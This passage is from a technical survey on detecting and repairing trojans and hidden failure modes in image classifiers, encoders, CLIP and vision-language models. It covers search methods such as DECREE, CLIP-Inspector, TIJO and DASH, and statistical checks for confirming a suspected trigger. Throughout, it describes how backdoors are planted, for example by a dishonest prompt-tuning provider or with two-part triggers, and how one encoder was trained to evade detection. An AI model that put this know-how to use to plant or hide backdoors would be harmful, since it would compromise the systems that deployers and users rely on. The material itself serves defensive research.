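The user study in *DiG-IN* tested a different use of the method, editing a photograph until the classifier assigns it to another chosen class. Thirty volunteers compared its edits with those of an older method on up to 30 pairs of classes. They preferred DiG-IN in 59.5% of cases and the older method in 18.1%, and judged 76% of DiG-IN's pictures realistic, compared with 40% of the older method's. The study left out cases where either method failed to reach a probability of 80% for the chosen class. It shows that the pictures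 look good, but the volunteers did not try to identify an unknown weakness in the classifier.

To find a trojan, f would be the suspect network and g a reference model. Augustin and colleagues did not test this. They start each disagreement search from "a photograph of" the class in question, so a search for the fork would have to remove a cicada and add a fork within 15 rounds. Starting from several unrelated scenes would be more promising.

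### Steering each denoising step towards an error

A cheaper approach leaves the generator's inputs alone and adjusts each denoising step as it happens. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, call their version RiskyDiff. At each step, the program estimates the finished picture x̂ from the noisy one and computes

R = ℓ(f(x̂), y) + λ · CLIP(x̂) · CLIP(y)

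The loss ℓ is large when classifier f does not recognise the intended class y. The second term is larger when CLIP's embedding of the picture is closer to its embedding of the class name. The program then changes its estimate of the noise ε to

ε − s · √(1 − ᾱ) · ∇R / ‖∇R‖

where ᾱ is the share of the original image's variance that remains at that step and s sets the strength of the push. One pass through the denoising steps produces a finished picture. RiskyDiff also chooses promising starting points, using a small network trained to predict which validation images the classifier gets wrong.

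The CLIP term is needed because the easiest way to stop a classifier from answering "cat" is to draw something else. Two earlier methods turned some of the supposed cats into animals that looked more like tigers, so "tiger" was arguably the right answer. RiskyDiff's pictures made a ResNet-50 fail 71.5% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 65.1% and 12.5% for the earlier methods. Some of its pictures suggest why the classifier failed. In one, the lighting on a gorilla's face resembles the black and white fur of a colobus monkey.

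Yu and colleagues support their claim that the pictures still belong to their class with examples and a retraining test. Adding the pictures to the training data raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.4% to 79.7%, while pictures from the earlier methods raised it to at most 78.8%. This evidence is indirect, since a set of pictures can help training even if some labels are wrong. CLIP is also a weak check for pictures that don't belong to their class, because it doesn't reliably detect whether a concept is present.

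Pictures made to fool the ResNet-50 on ImageNet also fooled three other networks 39% to 43% of the time. The pictures that fooled the other networks too may be hard for any classifier, or may not show the intended class at all, so they are weak evidence of a trojan. RiskyDiff also counts any wrong answer as a success, so a search for one target class would need to replace the loss with that class's score.

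### Choosing the words of a prompt by gradient

A person still has to work out which part of a picture matters. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a readable prompt instead. It starts from a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and fills them in using BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words. On its own, BERT would choose the most likely English words, so DEXTER puts a "soft prompt" in front of the sentence, a list of 768 adjustable numbers that influences BERT's choices but doesn't correspond to any word. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the completed sentence, and the classifier scores the picture. DEXTER then passes the gradient of the target's score back through all three models and uses it to update only the soft prompt.

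The difficulty is that a choice between words has no slope. A sentence contains "fork" or "spoon", and nothing in between. DEXTER uses a technique called the Gumbel-softmax to get round this. For each word j in the vocabulary, it takes BERT's logit lⱼ, adds a random number gⱼ, and computes

yⱼ = exp((lⱼ + gⱼ) / τ) / Σ exp((lᵢ + gᵢ) / τ)

where the temperature τ is 1 in DEXTER. The random numbers follow a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, which makes each word come out on top exactly as often as its ordinary softmax probability. For a vocabulary of three words, one draw might look like this:

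| Word | Logit | Softmax probability | Random number | Sum | y | Word passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 2.0 | 57% | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Spoon | 1.5 | 35% | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Leaf | 0.0 | 8% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 |

The generator receives only the word "spoon". When the program computes the gradient, it replaces that choice with the smooth mixture of 0.39, 0.53 and 0.07, so the gradient also shows whether more "fork" would have helped. A table then translates BERT's words into the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text network. Words with no counterpart become a row of zeros, which gives the generator no useful input, so the search learns to avoid them.

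In early experiments, the gradient was too small by the time it had passed back through the classifier and the generator. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second loss with a shorter path. For each blank, the program remembers the word with the best record so far and adds

−log(BERT's probability for that word)

to the loss, which pulls BERT towards it directly. It judges a word by its average over all the pictures made with it. If "fork" has produced losses of 0.9, 1.5 and 1.2, its average is 1.2, and it replaces a remembered word with a loss of 1.6. A word that worked once by luck is less likely to take over.

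Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on 30 classes from SalientImageNet, a dataset in which people have labelled the five most important neurons for each class as "core" (part of the object) or "spurious" (something that merely accompanies it). In 15 of the classes all five were core, and in the other 15 all five were spurious. They made 100 pictures from each prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the target:

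| Source of the prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43% | 86% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41% | 79% |
| Captions from DiffExplainer, an earlier method | 33% | 48% |
| DEXTER without the second loss | 16% | 8% |
| DEXTER | 63% | 88% |

The second loss is necessary. For core classes, DEXTER did only slightly better than the class name. The gain came from the spurious classes, where adding the usual surroundings helped. For example, none of the five most important features of "dog sled" included a sled.

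Two other tests used datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. DEXTER's words were "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. In CelebA, few blond people are men, and the words for "blonde" were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". Carnemolla and colleagues used the words to sort the training images into groups, then retrained the classifiers to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group was 90.5% for Waterbirds and 91.3% for CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% after ordinary training. The best competing methods reached 92.4% and 90.4%, but they needed data to find the groups, while DEXTER took its words from the classifier alone.

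DEXTER can also write a report on whether a class is biased. It makes 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to that class, has a language model caption each one, and asks the model to look for bias in the captions. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this with FairFaces, a collection of face photographs. They trained one classifier on balanced data and another on data with too many men aged 20 to 29 and too many women aged 50 to 59. The report on the second classifier's younger class mentioned an excess of men, but it listed skin tone and idealised facial features first, although the planted bias concerned only gender. An engineer who did not know about the planted bias might have investigated those features instead.

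The 100 paid participants in DEXTER's user study were told which gender bias the researchers had introduced or removed, then asked how well the report identified it. Their average rating was 4.0 out of 5. In the other half of the study, participants compared generated pictures with the regions of real photographs that activated a neuron. They more often found a similarity of meaning or context in DEXTER's pictures, and a similarity of shape, colour or texture in DiffExplainer's. They also answered "none" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant, but not by much (p = 0.032).

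### Access, cost and output

The methods need different things from the searcher, and their results call for different amounts of interpretation.

| | TextCAVs | DiG-IN | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspect network | Activations and last-layer weights | Gradients back to the pixels | Gradients back to the pixels |
| Other requirements | Photographs to fit the maps; a word list; preferably a reference model | A second classifier, or training images for single neurons | No photographs |
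| Main cost | Fitting the maps once | 375 denoising steps per picture | About ten minutes per class |
| Output | Ranked words | Pictures | Words, pictures and a report |

At ten minutes per class, DEXTER would take about a week to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes on hardware like the three H100 processors Carnemolla and colleagues used. If the searcher has photographs, TextCAVs is the natural first step because it can rank a long list of words for every class with almost no extra computation. The searcher can then use the slower methods on classes with suspicious words, or to look for triggers that the word list may have missed.

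### The generator's habits and the class's usual features

If Stable Diffusion nearly always draws a snorkel in turquoise water, the pictures for "snorkel" will contain turquoise water whether or not the classifier responds to it, because nothing in the search removes details that don't lower the score. Carnemolla and colleagues checked for such effects by starting the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for "tiger", and found that this made almost no difference to the final scores.

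They also added the most prominent cue from each report to a plain prompt. The share of pictures assigned to the right class rose from 65% to 81% on average, with gains in 20 of the 30 classes. For "rifle", the cue was people in dark clothing, and the share fell by 17 points. The test can catch invented cues, but it relies on Stable Diffusion again. Adding "ocean" to a prompt might raise the share for snorkels only because the generator then draws them better.

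DEXTER found "baseball player" biased in four different networks, and Carnemolla and colleagues suggest that the training data caused it. But all four tests used the same generator, so a bias in the generator could also explain the agreement. Checking with a second generator and real photographs, as Wiles and colleagues did, would help separate the two explanations.

A formula from Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes it easier to see how the generator and the network share responsibility for a picture. They argue that a good search should produce picture x with a probability proportional to

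p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is how often the generator would draw it anyway, s(x) is the score under study and β sets how much the score counts. The first factor comes from the generator and the second from the network. Suppose β is 1, the score is the cicada logit, and pictures come in only three kinds:

| Picture shows | Generator's own share | Logit in suspect network | Logit in reference model | Share using the logit | Share using the difference |
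|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cicada | 10% | 8 | 8 | 98.7% | 5% |
| A fork | 0.1% | 8 | 1 | 1.0% | 52% |
| Neither | 89.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 43% |

The fork raises the logit as much as a cicada does, but the generator produces cicadas 100 times as often, so a search that uses the logit alone returns a cicada almost every time. The fork's logit would have to be higher by ln 100, or about 4.6, for it to be returned as often. A search for the single best picture can also return a cicada, since a real cicada may score higher than an unreliable trigger. In one DEXTER run for the class "patio", the remembered words went from "tree" and "window" through "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio".

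So these searches are good at finding shortcuts that appear in most of a class's training images, such as water behind waterbirds, but much less suited to finding a rare trigger that competes with the class itself. TextCAVs' subtraction and DiG-IN's disagreement objective both use the difference from a reference model, as in the last column, which removes most of that competition. Without a reference model, a searcher can penalise resemblance to the class or, with DEXTER, ban the class's name and close synonyms from the blanks.

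Zhou and colleagues also criticise prompt-based searches because they miss features that are hard to put into words. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses a feature's activation to steer each denoising step instead of searching for a prompt. They compared it with DiffExplainer and an older optimisation method on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.9, and the other two methods averaged about 1.9.

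Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that preferring natural-looking pictures can hide evidence that looks unnatural. In the formula, a picture that the generator never draws has p(x) = 0, and no score can offset that.

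## Searching models that have no fixed list of classes

Most of the searches so far target a class, such as "cicada", and many repeat the work for every class on the model's list. Many newer image models have no such list. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, and users decide what to do with it. CLIP compares that embedding with captions the user writes, and a vision-language model answers questions about a picture in free text. Reese and colleagues report that a detection method that works for one kind of AI often fails for another, and that their teams had to do a lot of work to adapt their methods.

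One workaround is to build an ordinary classifier on top of an encoder and scan that. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, showed why this is unreliable. They trojaned an encoder so that any picture with the trigger got almost the same embedding as a photograph of the house number 1. They trained three classifiers on its embeddings and scanned each with Neural Cleanse, which flags classifiers that score above 2. The classifier for house numbers scored 2.18, but those for everyday objects and traffic signs scored only 1.23 and 1.49, because the attacker's target was not among their classes. An engineer would have to guess the target to know which classifier to scan.

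Someone attacking a vision-language model can choose from far more targets. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes early attacks that made a model output an arbitrary phrase, and later ones that use altered pictures to bias what the model says. Nobody can scan every possible phrase, so the search needs a different aim:

| Model | Output | What to look for instead of a class |
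|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | An embedding | A small pattern that gives different pictures nearly the same embedding |
| CLIP | Similarity to the user's captions | A faint change that moves unrelated pictures to one caption |
| Question-answering model with a two-part trigger | An answer | A change to both picture and question that forces one answer |
| Vision-language model | Free text | An answer that is clearly wrong, such as "yes" when asked about an absent object |

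### Encoders: a pattern that makes all pictures alike

Feng and colleagues measured how similar the embeddings of 1,024 random pictures were. In a clean encoder, stamping a trigger on all of them raised the average cosine similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. In a trojaned encoder it rose from 0.24 to 0.99, because the trigger moved every picture close to the target. Their method, DECREE, looks for a small pattern that has this effect, whatever the target is. It searches for the mask m and pattern that

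minimise |m| while the average of cos(E(x′ₚ), E(x′_q)) stays above 0.99

Here E is the encoder, and x′ₚ and x′_q are two clean pictures stamped with the same mask and pattern, as in Neural Cleanse. The average covers all pairs in a batch. There are no other classes to compare the mask with, so DECREE divides the mask's size by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, this threshold is met when the mask replaces fewer than about 102 of the 1,024 pixels.

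DECREE flagged 330 of 333 trojaned encoders and wrongly flagged two of 111 clean ones. It needs only one search per encoder, which took 15 to 20 seconds on small models. The pictures used in the search don't have to come from the encoder's training data. In all three misses, the target was described in words instead of shown in a photograph. An attacker who uses several captions for one target, such as "a picture of truck" and "a nice photo of truck", spreads the triggered embeddings out a little.

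Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on strong trojans. When the target was an image, they used only encoders whose trigger worked at least 99% of the time. They also trained one encoder to keep the embeddings of triggered images apart, which raised the mask's share to 0.14, and DECREE missed it. The trigger's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%, still more than twice the fork's. DECREE may also miss triggers that spread over the whole picture.

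The search does not reveal the target, but an engineer could look for it by finding which of many captions and photographs has the embedding closest to the one the stamped pictures share. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs the trojan's features instead of a patch. On CLIP and two related models, the method's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of trojans found, was 88% to 93%. The defences *BackdoorIDS* (2026) and *DEFUSE* (2026) identify triggered pictures as they arrive, so they cannot help someone who has none.

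### CLIP: one faint change for each candidate caption

Checking the encoder is not enough if the trojan is elsewhere. A company that wants to adapt CLIP to its own pictures may pay a provider for prompt tuning, which leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. In the version Jindal and colleagues studied, the provider trains a small extra network that uses each picture's embedding to adjust the prompts for all the classes. A dishonest provider can plant a trojan in this network. A picture with the trigger then keeps a nearly normal embedding, but the network shifts the text embeddings so that the target class's prompt is the closest to it. DECREE would probably find nothing, because the encoder contains no trojan.

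CLIP-Inspector therefore searches through the whole classifier. For each candidate class, it maximises the same kind of margin as MMBD, but with cosine similarities in place of logits. A single change must also work on about 1,000 unrelated, unlabelled pictures, unlike in MMBD, and no colour value may change by more than 4/255, or about four brightness levels. The search passes through the pictures once, in 32 steps.

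Jindal and colleagues then measure how often the change works on other pictures and the average loss during the search. They express both as standard deviations from the average class and subtract the second from the first. A class whose success rate is 3 standard deviations above average and whose loss is 2.5 below scores 5.5. They standardise these scores again and flag the model if any class reaches 2.

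CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of 50 models, missing two of the 40 trojaned ones and flagging one of the ten clean ones. Its AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which looks for small masks and is poorly suited to faint changes over the whole picture. CLIP-Inspector also found 37 of the 40 target classes and wrongly flagged three of 2,220 classes, while Neural Cleanse found four targets and wrongly flagged 140 classes.

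One false alarm in ten clean models is a rough estimate. The threshold of 2 looks low, because if the scores of 50 clean classes followed a normal distribution, at least one would exceed it in about 68% of models. In one test, Jindal and colleagues also rejected a class because its reconstructed trigger worked on less than half of the pictures. A rule like that would explain why false alarms were rare. They recommend setting the threshold with a few models whose status is known. All three errors came from datasets whose classes were already hard for the model to tell apart.

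CLIP-Inspector still needs a list of candidate classes. In the tests, this list (50 classes for most datasets) always included the attacker's target. Scanning 50 classes took just under an hour on one A100 processor, so scanning 20,000 nouns would take up to 17 days. The result also doesn't show what the trigger looks like, because the change to the image is almost invisible. Jindal and colleagues did not test semantic triggers, such as a fork, and say that nobody has yet demonstrated one on CLIP. A change limited to 4/255 is too small to draw a fork, so the search could expose such a trojan only if some faint pattern had the same effect.

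The CLIP-Inspector paper also tests ten models trained to respond to the exact trigger and ignore slightly altered copies. This training reduced the attack's average success from about 98% to 64%. The paper reports that CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of the ten. But that count excludes one model because its reconstructed trigger worked only 31% of the time and includes another whose trigger worked 32% of the time, so a consistent rule would give seven.

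### Finding the caption first

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, avoid a separate search for every caption. They make one universal perturbation that causes as many errors as possible, without choosing what the wrong answers should be. They then compare how often the model gives each label y with and without the perturbation:

target = the label with the largest P_perturbed(y) − P_clean(y)

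In a CLIP model with a trojan for "mushroom", that label's share rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The search had found the weakness that the attacker created. It still requires candidate labels, but adding one takes only another text embedding and some comparisons. The formula always returns a label, even for a clean model, so an engineer should also check that the rise is unusually large.

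InverTune then reconstructs a trigger for that label by minimising

5 · L_align + 0.5 · L_emb + L_sim + 0.01 · |m|

L_align is the cross-entropy for the target's caption among all the candidate captions. L_emb is the distance between the picture's embeddings with and without the trigger, and L_sim measures how different the two pictures look. The first term makes the model more likely to match the picture to the target's caption, while the other two keep the trigger from changing the picture and its embedding more than necessary. Sun and colleagues wanted the reconstructed triggers to have the same effect as the attacker's, but not necessarily the same appearance. The reconstructed triggers worked on 76% to 91% of pictures across six kinds of attack.

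They tested this by using the reconstructed triggers to repair the models. For the BadCLIP attack (not the prompt-tuning attack of the same name that Jindal and colleagues used), the repair reduced the real trigger's success rate from 98.36% to 0.49%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. When they used the universal perturbation for the repair instead, the real trigger still worked 54.33% of the time. The perturbation was enough to identify the target, but the second search recovered much more of the mechanism the real trigger uses.

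### Triggers split between a picture and a question

Some question-answering models choose from a fixed list of answers, so an engineer can scan every answer. The scan can still fail if the trigger has two parts. Suppose a model gives the attacker's answer only when the picture contains a certain patch and the question contains the word "consider". A search that changes only the picture or only the question will miss this trigger because it never combines the patch with the word.

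Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, search for both parts together. The models they tested first use an object detector to find 36 regions of the picture and describe each with a list of numbers. This makes it hard to optimise a patch, because the detector may not select the region that contains it, or may discard its details. TIJO therefore leaves the pixels alone and adds one list of numbers, f, to the descriptions of all 36 regions. For each possible answer y, it looks for the words t and the list f that minimise the average of

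ℓ(y, model(question + t, region descriptions + f))

It adjusts f by following the gradient. A word cannot change gradually, so TIJO estimates how much each replacement w would change the loss:

(e(w) − e(current word)) · ∇ℓ

where e is a word's embedding and ∇ℓ is the gradient at the current word. Suppose the current word is (1, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1). Replacing it with "consider" at (0, 1) gives −2 − 1 = −3, and replacing it with "perhaps" at (1, 1) gives −1, so the search chooses "consider".

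The lowest loss over all the answers then serves to separate trojaned models from clean ones. The AUC depended on which parts the search could change:

| Planted trigger | Search changes picture only | Search changes question only | Search changes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Plain patch | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Word and patch together | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

The best earlier method for two-part triggers, which analyzed the model's weights, had an AUC of 0.60. Neural Cleanse and TABOR did no better than guessing. Adding f to only one region reduced TIJO's AUC from 0.92 to 0.72.

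When Sur and colleagues separated the models by the success rate of the reconstructed trigger instead of the loss, the AUC fell to 0.53, because some combinations also worked on clean models. A few clean models had a loss close to zero, and the researchers call these cases natural trojans. Like TopoTrigger, TIJO needs a classifier trained on models of known status, which it uses to separate high losses from low ones.

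TIJO can turn f back into a picture by optimising a patch until it changes the region descriptions in the same way as f. These patches resembled the attacker's patches when the attacker had also optimised theirs.

### Wrong answers from vision-language models

When the output is free text and nobody knows what an attacker might have planted, a searcher can still look for answers that are wrong. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train one model to find questions that another answers incorrectly. The "questioner" sees a photograph and writes questions about it. The model under test answers them, and a larger model, the "verifier", judges whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the questioner to earn more of the reward

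R = a · (D_meaning + D_wording) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V)

V is 1 for a valid question and C is 1 for a correct answer, so only a valid question with a wrong answer scores above 0. D_meaning is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier failure on the same photograph. D_wording is 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of earlier failures that began with the same words. If a and b are 1, a new failure with a similarity of 0.7 and an opening shared by four earlier failures scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. An invalid question receives a penalty of 1.

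Jain and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to both ask and answer questions about 1,000 photographs. The model got 47.58% of the valid questions wrong, compared with 39.89% for the best method without reinforcement learning. The questions tested 126 distinct skills, such as detecting damage or comparing parts, whether or not the model failed at them. The best method without reinforcement learning tested 109. Without the two diversity terms, the failure rate rose to 66.70%, but the questioner repeated a few kinds of question and covered only 108 skills.

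A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the results. People agreed with its judgments of the answers only 75% of the time, so the failure rates are approximate. A stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, failed on 29% of the questions from a questioner trained against it, but failed on about half of the ones about reading signs and logos.

This search changes the questions and leaves the photographs alone. It can show that a model misreads signs, but not that some object in the picture causes the error. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, who also developed DiG-IN, do search for pictures. They ask a vision-language model "Can you see a leopard in this image?" and adjust a diffusion model's inputs to minimise

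−log p("Yes") − log(1 − p_detector(leopard))

The second term uses a separate object detector to keep the search from producing pictures of leopards. A picture without a leopard might score 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.02 on the detector, for a loss of 0.13. A picture of a real leopard that scored 0.99 and 0.95 would have a loss of 3.0.

The program then retrieves similar real photographs from a huge web collection and keeps those for which the model outputs "yes" but the detector finds no leopard. For each one, it retrieves up to 50 more like it to check whether the error is systematic, then groups the results. One group for "leopard" consisted of pictures of beads. The researchers suggest this may be because beads with a leopard pattern are called "leopard beads".

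The optimised pictures led to 3,895 groups across 380 objects for the model PaliGemma. Text queries written by a language model led to 1,892 groups, which stayed closer to obvious associations, such as sheet music for "cello". Augustin and colleagues found more than 19,000 groups across three models and both kinds of query, counting groups found by both kinds twice.

*DASH* replaces the list of classes with a list of objects to ask the model about. An engineer who suspected a trojan could replace the answer "Yes" with a phrase an attacker might have planted, but would have to guess the phrase. *EntropyScan* (2026) instead looks for signs of a trojan in the model's visual attention.

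Some natural failures occur only when a particular picture is paired with a particular wording, much like a two-part trigger. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) generates variants of both and tests each combination in four versions: the original, the new picture alone, the new question alone, and both together. It counts a failure as joint only if the model gets the first three right and the last one wrong, and a judge model confirms that the correct answer has not changed. These checks removed 22.5% of the apparent joint failures. On three families of general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 112 to 250 of every 1,000 joint tests produced a confirmed failure.

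Even then, the effects of the two changes may simply add up. Suppose the correct answer leads the wrong one by 5 points in the original, 2 with only the new picture and 2.5 with only the new question. The changes reduce the lead by 3 and 2.5 points, so together they should bring it to −0.5, which is a failure. If each reduced the lead by only 1 point, the expected lead would be 3, and a failure would mean that the picture and the wording interact. Only 16.5% of the confirmed failures for which Duan and colleagues had scores showed this kind of interaction. VLTest makes new variants for every starting picture, so someone looking for a general trigger would still have to work out what the failures have in common.

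## Confirming the cause and repairing the model

Suppose an engineer looks through a set of failures and guesses that forks cause them. The success rate from the search is weak evidence for this guess, because the search picked forks for their high success rate.

### Why the best candidate looks better than it is

If a search like SNAFUE pastes 300 pictures into the same 50 photographs, and each picture truly produces the target class 10% of the time, each should succeed on about 5 of the 50. The counts vary by luck, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.1, and roughly one picture in 310 will succeed on 12 or more. The best of the 300 will therefore succeed on about 12 of 50, or 24%, although it is no better than the rest. About 17 pictures will succeed on at least 9, so all of the top ten will probably appear to work at least 18% of the time.

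A picture that won by luck should fall back to about 10% when retested on new photographs. Fifty new photographs may be too few for the retest. A picture with a true success rate of 10% will succeed on 9 or more of them about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 24% will succeed on 8 or fewer about one time in eight. With 200 photographs, the first should succeed on about 20 and the second on about 48, so a tester will rarely mistake one for the other.

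### Testing one candidate

For a suspected fork trigger with the target "cicada", the test could go like this:

1. Write down the feature, the source class, the target class and the success rate that would count as confirmation.
2. Collect about 200 photographs of the source class that the search did not use.
3. Run the network on the unmodified photographs and count how many it already assigns to the target.
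4. Paste the fork into each photograph at a random position.
5. Paste control pictures of the same size into the same positions.
6. Repeat with versions of the fork that differ in one property, such as colour or shape.
7. Show the same altered photographs to a reference model, if there is one.

The results for 200 photographs of geese might be:

| Pasted picture | Photographs labelled "cicada" |
|---|---|
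| None | 1 |
| Grey square | 2 |
| Spoon | 7 |
| Fork | 62 |
| Fork in black and white | 58 |
| Fork without its prongs | 9 |
| Fork, shown to the reference model | 1 |

Adding the fork causes 61 more errors than the baseline, a success rate of 30.5%. The grey square shows that covering part of the goose isn't enough to cause the failure, and the spoon shows that most of the effect is specific to forks. The effect depends on the fork's prongs and hardly at all on its colour. The reference model handles forks, so the weakness is in this network.

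Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested their triggers on clean networks as a control. The clean networks chose the target class about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet. Those are the rates expected by chance with 10, 100 and 200 classes, so the triggers' effect came from the poisoned training.

If the engineer has real photographs in which a fork seems to cause the error, they can also check this by covering the fork. If the network still outputs "cicada", something else in the scene is enough to cause the error.

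### Separating several possible causes

Changing one property at a time can miss causes that act together, as with the minivan in the snowy forest. A designed experiment varies several properties at once, following a plan that still lets the engineer separate their effects.

Suppose the suspicious picture shows a fork on a white plate on a wooden table. The engineer makes all eight combinations of the three features and tries each on 50 photographs:

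| | No fork | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Neither plate nor wood | 0% | 30% |
| Plate only | 2% | 32% |
| Wood only | 0% | 28% |
| Plate and wood | 2% | 30% |

The error rate averages 30% with the fork and 1% without it. For the plate the averages are 16.5% and 14.5%. Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, turns such differences into a score for each feature:

F = variation between the groups' averages / variation within the groups

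For the fork, each group has 200 photographs and its average differs from the overall average by 0.145, so the numerator is 200 × (0.145² + 0.145²), or 8.41. Dividing this by the variation within the groups, about 0.11, gives an F of about 76. A feature with no effect has an F of about 1 on average, and the plate has an F of only 0.3.

With many features, testing every combination takes too long, so statisticians often test only a fraction of them. Here the fraction could be the fork alone, the plate alone, the wood alone and all three together. If the cause is a plate on wood and the fork has no effect, only the combination of all three produces errors, so all three features appear equally responsible. Testing a fraction is therefore good for ruling features out, but the engineer should then test the remaining features in every combination.

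Sarkar (2026) applied this approach to image models in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*. Sarkar says eight combinations are enough to isolate the effects of five two-valued features, but this is true only if no two features interact. The reported tests used far more than eight pictures.

In the first test, a network had to recognise three simple shapes. Sarkar trained it on 30,000 pictures with two planted faults: the horizontal position gave away the shape, and the pictures showed only a few of the 40 possible orientations. Sarkar then computed F from the network's losses on 5,000 balanced pictures:

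| Feature | F before repair | F after repair | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 45.9 | 20.3 | Few orientations in training |
| Size | 5.8 | 26.3 | None |
| Horizontal position | 2.1 | 1.0 | Gave away the shape |
| Vertical position | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |

All four features were statistically significant before the repair, even after correction for multiple tests. By Sarkar's rule, size and vertical position should also have counted as shortcuts, but the paper does not classify them as faults. Someone who didn't know what Sarkar had planted would have had more features to investigate.

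Horizontal position scores low because averaging over shapes hides the shortcut. Suppose the network calls everything on the left a square, everything in the middle an ellipse and everything on the right a heart. On balanced pictures it is right a third of the time in every position, so the average loss hardly changes with position. The shortcut appears only when the analysis compares combinations of shape and position. A trigger tied to one source class is also hard to detect this way, because its effect almost disappears in an average over all classes. Sarkar acknowledges that cases with strong interactions may need a fuller analysis.

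A second test used 400 computer-drawn scenes in which a network had to outline objects. Background complexity scored by far the highest, at 89.8, which suggested that the network had learned a shortcut from its training scenes.

### From synthetic pictures to real ones

A designed experiment depends on the generator changing only what the engineer asks it to. To test what happens when it changes something else too, Sarkar used a generator whose "rough" style also made objects 30% larger and whose "sketchy" style made them 21% smaller. The score for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, while the score for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. An engineer who trusted those scores would have blamed style for errors that size had caused.

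Generators also leave things out. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that recent ones score about 0.90 on GenEval, a test of simple prompts, up from 0.61 in 2023. On the paper's own 801 very hard prompts, which ask for things like 23 dice that add up to 131, the best text-to-image model met every requirement only 23.9% of the time. A goose beside a fork should be much easier. Still, *EPIC* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image, an openly available generator, got only 31.29% of 240 prompts from GenEval2, a successor to GenEval, entirely right.

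The kind of mistake an image generator makes matters as much as the number of mistakes. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) scored four commercial generators on 48 hard prompts, with partial credit for each requirement. The two best scored 84.8 and 82.3 out of 100 and lost points mainly for wrong counts and distorted shapes. When the prompt described a mailbox shaped like a car, all four wrote the address correctly, but two drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels. Such a picture would earn a fair score but be useless for testing a model on car-shaped mailboxes.

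A person should therefore check the generated pictures, including those the network classified correctly. Suppose the engineer generates 100 pictures of a goose with a fork, the fork is missing from 20, and the network makes 24 errors, all on the 80 that include it. The error rate on pictures with the fork is 24 / 80, or 30%, but someone who checked only the errors would report 24 out of 100, or 24%.

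Printing a patch is another way to test it outside the computer. In 2021, Casper and colleagues made 100 patches with their image generator, printed the ten that had worked best on screen, and photographed each one beside nine objects, including a banana, a toaster and a pair of jeans. The network had classified all nine objects correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, the probability it gave the target class averaged 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. The patches evidently worked well in some photographs and hardly at all in others.

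The average was more than half of what it had been on screen. Some of the drop may come from choosing the ten best patches, whose on-screen scores were probably raised by luck. The 90 photographs share ten patches and nine objects, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent tests. Testing printed ordinary pictures of the target class as well would have shown how much of the effect came from putting any printed picture beside the object.

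Whether the engineer needs real photographs depends on the trigger. If an attacker would add a smiley by editing the image file, pasting one into test images reproduces the attack. A fork would be a physical object in the scene, so the engineer needs photographs of real forks before estimating how often the failure will happen in use. Real photographs are also necessary if the cut edges of a pasted picture or the generator's style could be causing the errors. A handful may not be enough, because if forks cause the error 30% of the time, the network will still classify all of five photographs correctly 17% of the time and all of ten 3% of the time.

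### Retraining with the recovered trigger

Once the engineer has confirmed a trigger, the most direct repair is to stamp it on clean images, keep their correct labels and train the network on them. The network then learns that a goose with a fork is still a goose. Training on unstamped images at the same time helps preserve its other abilities. The engineer minimises

ℓ(f(x′), y) + ℓ(f(x), y)

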